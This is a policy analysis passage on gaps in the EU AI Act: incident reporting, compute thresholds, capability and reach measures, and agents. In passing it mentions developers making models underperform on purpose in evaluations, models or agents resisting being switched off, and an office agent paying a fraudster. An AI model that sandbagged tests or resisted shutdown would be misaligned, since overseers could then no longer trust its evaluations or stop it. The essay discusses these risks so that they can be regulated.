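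Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies might not have to report future incidents. The duty to report could depend on whether a released model was involved. If a model on the European market is involved in an attack, its provider has reporting duties for that model, even if the others are unreleased. If every model involved is unreleased, the company can argue that it has no duty to report.

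Even when the duty applies, companies may be unsure what to report. The Act requires them to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another case, known as RubyGems, in which OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

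The Commission has requested information from AI companies while lawyers still disagree about the Act's scope. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as the first test of the rules. If a company refused to answer, arguing that the Act did not cover its model, the resulting case could settle the question.

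Supporters of the existing rules can reply that the Commission could close the gap by revising its guidelines. It could state that a model is on the market once employees use it in an internal system, and explain how much testing a company may do before then. The revised guidelines would be useful, but they would not bind the Court. The power to designate a model as having systemic risk helps much less, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, and the research exclusion is part of their definition.

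An amendment would be more reliable. Pistillo points out that California's frontier AI law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The EU could add a similar duty without mentioning AGI. A law that mentioned AGI but applied only to products on the market might not have covered the research model in July.

### When compute stops tracking ability

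The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while the American frontier laws start at 10^26. Kaplan stated in December 2026 that some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, so some of the world's most capable models are below the American threshold. His statement does not establish how many, if any, are below the EU's.

The EU's threshold could have the same problem before long. Suppose training benefits from the threefold yearly gain in algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimated. If a given level of ability takes $C_0$ operations to train today, then after $t$ years it takes:

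$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

If better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, abilities that take 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. They would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP soon after that. If the factor were six, they would fall below it in about 15 months.

Frontier developers usually spend such savings on better models, so their newest systems may stay above the threshold. Models that fall below it will more often come from companies catching up. If a model can help someone design a biological weapon in 2026, an equally capable one will still be able to in 2029, when a smaller company might train it with less than 10^25 FLOP.

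The threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a faster way to contest the presumption, or basing the tier on something other than compute.

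Raising the threshold would keep the tier small but miss more efficient models, while lowering it would catch those models along with many harmless ones, so no single figure can solve both problems. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) question whether training compute is either sufficient or necessary for judging risk. They expect it to become a worse proxy as developers distil, fine-tune and specialise smaller models. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the rules, supported the project behind the paper, but Burden and colleagues' finding that a small distilled model outscored a much larger one also supports its argument.

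In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest measuring ability directly. Like Burden and colleagues, they wrote for the Joint Research Centre. They start with a varied set of existing benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so much of the information in the scores overlaps. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. In a study that Hobbhahn and colleagues cite, three such combinations explained 97% of the variation.

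The analysis gives each benchmark a weight, and the weighted results add up to one capability score. In simplified form:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the model's result on benchmark $i$, and $w_i$ is that benchmark's weight. A model has high-impact capabilities if its score $S$ is at least as high as that of a reference model chosen by the regulator.

Suppose the weights are 0.3 for general knowledge, 0.3 for science, 0.2 for mathematics and 0.2 for programming. The reference model gets 70, 50, 75 and 90 on the four tests, so its score is 69. A new model gets 76, 62, 70 and 85, for a score of 72.4. It passes, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, because its gains in knowledge and science outweigh its lower results in mathematics and programming.

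Hobbhahn and colleagues would let a developer skip the remaining tests if its model did badly on a single benchmark, to save work. They also propose safeguards against companies that make a model underperform on purpose, and recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. Their example uses GPT-4o as the reference, and a regulator that still used it today would put many ordinary models in the stricter tier.

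A capability score has two drawbacks as a guide to the dangers of AGI. Unlike compute, it is unavailable until developers have at least a partly trained model to test, and that model may already be able to cause harm. The benchmarks also measure skill at mathematics, programming and answering questions, so they provide little evidence of whether a model will obey its operators. Two models with the same score could behave very differently when someone tries to switch them off. The score is more useful for deciding which models need a thorough safety assessment than for replacing that assessment.

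Another proposal is to count users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises a study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, also for the Joint Research Centre. Companies would report each month how many people used their models through chat interfaces and other software. Models with a few thousand users would be exempt, while a model with millions could face additional oversight even if it was far from the frontier, because a small bias can affect public opinion if millions of people encounter it every day. Röttger, Hovy and their co-authors acknowledge that the rules would then cover more companies and that regulators would need expertise in social effects such as misinformation.

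Reach is a sensible measure of those effects but a poor measure of the risk of losing control. The research model in the July incident was available only inside OpenAI, so it would have ranked below an ordinary public chatbot by number of users. Agents make the number of users even less informative, because one person can run thousands of them. Relying on reach alone would make a regulator less able to address the dangers of AGI.

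The Commission's existing powers address this problem much better than they address internal deployment. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, change the threshold and add benchmarks, and the designation criteria in Annex XIII include reach. An AGI that used little compute could therefore still enter the stricter tier, as long as it met the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

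However, the Commission first has to find out that such a model exists. Developers below the threshold have no automatic duty to notify it, so it might learn about a model from a newspaper or, as in July, from a company's blog. The safety chapter's drafters wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted a separate team to do this and the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In August 2026, the unit enforcing the model rules was still far smaller than that.

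### Agents between two sets of rules

Meyers and colleagues argue that agents do not fit neatly into either of the Act's main categories. The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, and an agent that does whatever its owner asks may not have any of the purposes the rules list. The rules for general-purpose AI apply to the model, but much of an agent's risk depends on what people let it do.

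Suppose a small firm builds an office assistant on another company's model, which is not in the tier for systemic risk. A customer connects the assistant to its email and payment systems, and the assistant sends money to a fraudster. The model's developer has given the firm the required documentation but has no duty under the Act to monitor the model after release. The assistant is not a high-risk system, because general office work is not a high-risk use. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act does not require the two companies to share information about such an incident. Another customer could have the same problem before being warned.

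The gap is smaller for agents built on the most capable models. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models, but it asks developers to consider the software that others will foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available when people use it. Developers may have to run new tests when a model gains access to more tools. Those who sell agents themselves must monitor how the model behaves in those products. OpenAI, for example, could not reasonably assess the model behind its Dots agents as though it only answered questions.

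A developer assessing a model in advance can foresee that customers will connect it to email, but not every combination of tools, instructions and other agents. Some products also combine models from several companies, and each developer might find its own model acceptable without testing how the models work together. The most important information about loss of control may be in the records of the firm that runs the agents.

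Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to observe how well contracts, market pressure and existing duties reduce the risks of general-purpose AI systems, and then to issue guidance based on what works. They also recommend general principles for cooperation between developers, product makers and users, with more sharing of information about incidents. They do not ask for a new legal category, so their approach has the advantage of not depending on a fixed idea of an agent, which could soon be out of date. But waiting for evidence makes more sense for errors that a company can reverse than for an agent that resists being shut down.

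The Commission could designate the models behind some agents for the stricter tier even if they fall below the compute threshold, because the criteria in Annex XIII include a model's autonomy and its access to tools. The model's developer would then have to monitor it and report serious incidents. The firm that built the agent would not take on those duties unless it had modified the model enough to become a provider itself.

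Guidance can explain how the existing rules apply to that firm, but it cannot add new ones. Transparency rules that reportedly took effect in August 2026 require the firm to tell people they are dealing with an AI. If its agent has no high-risk use, the AI Act does not require the firm to test whether a person can stop the agent.
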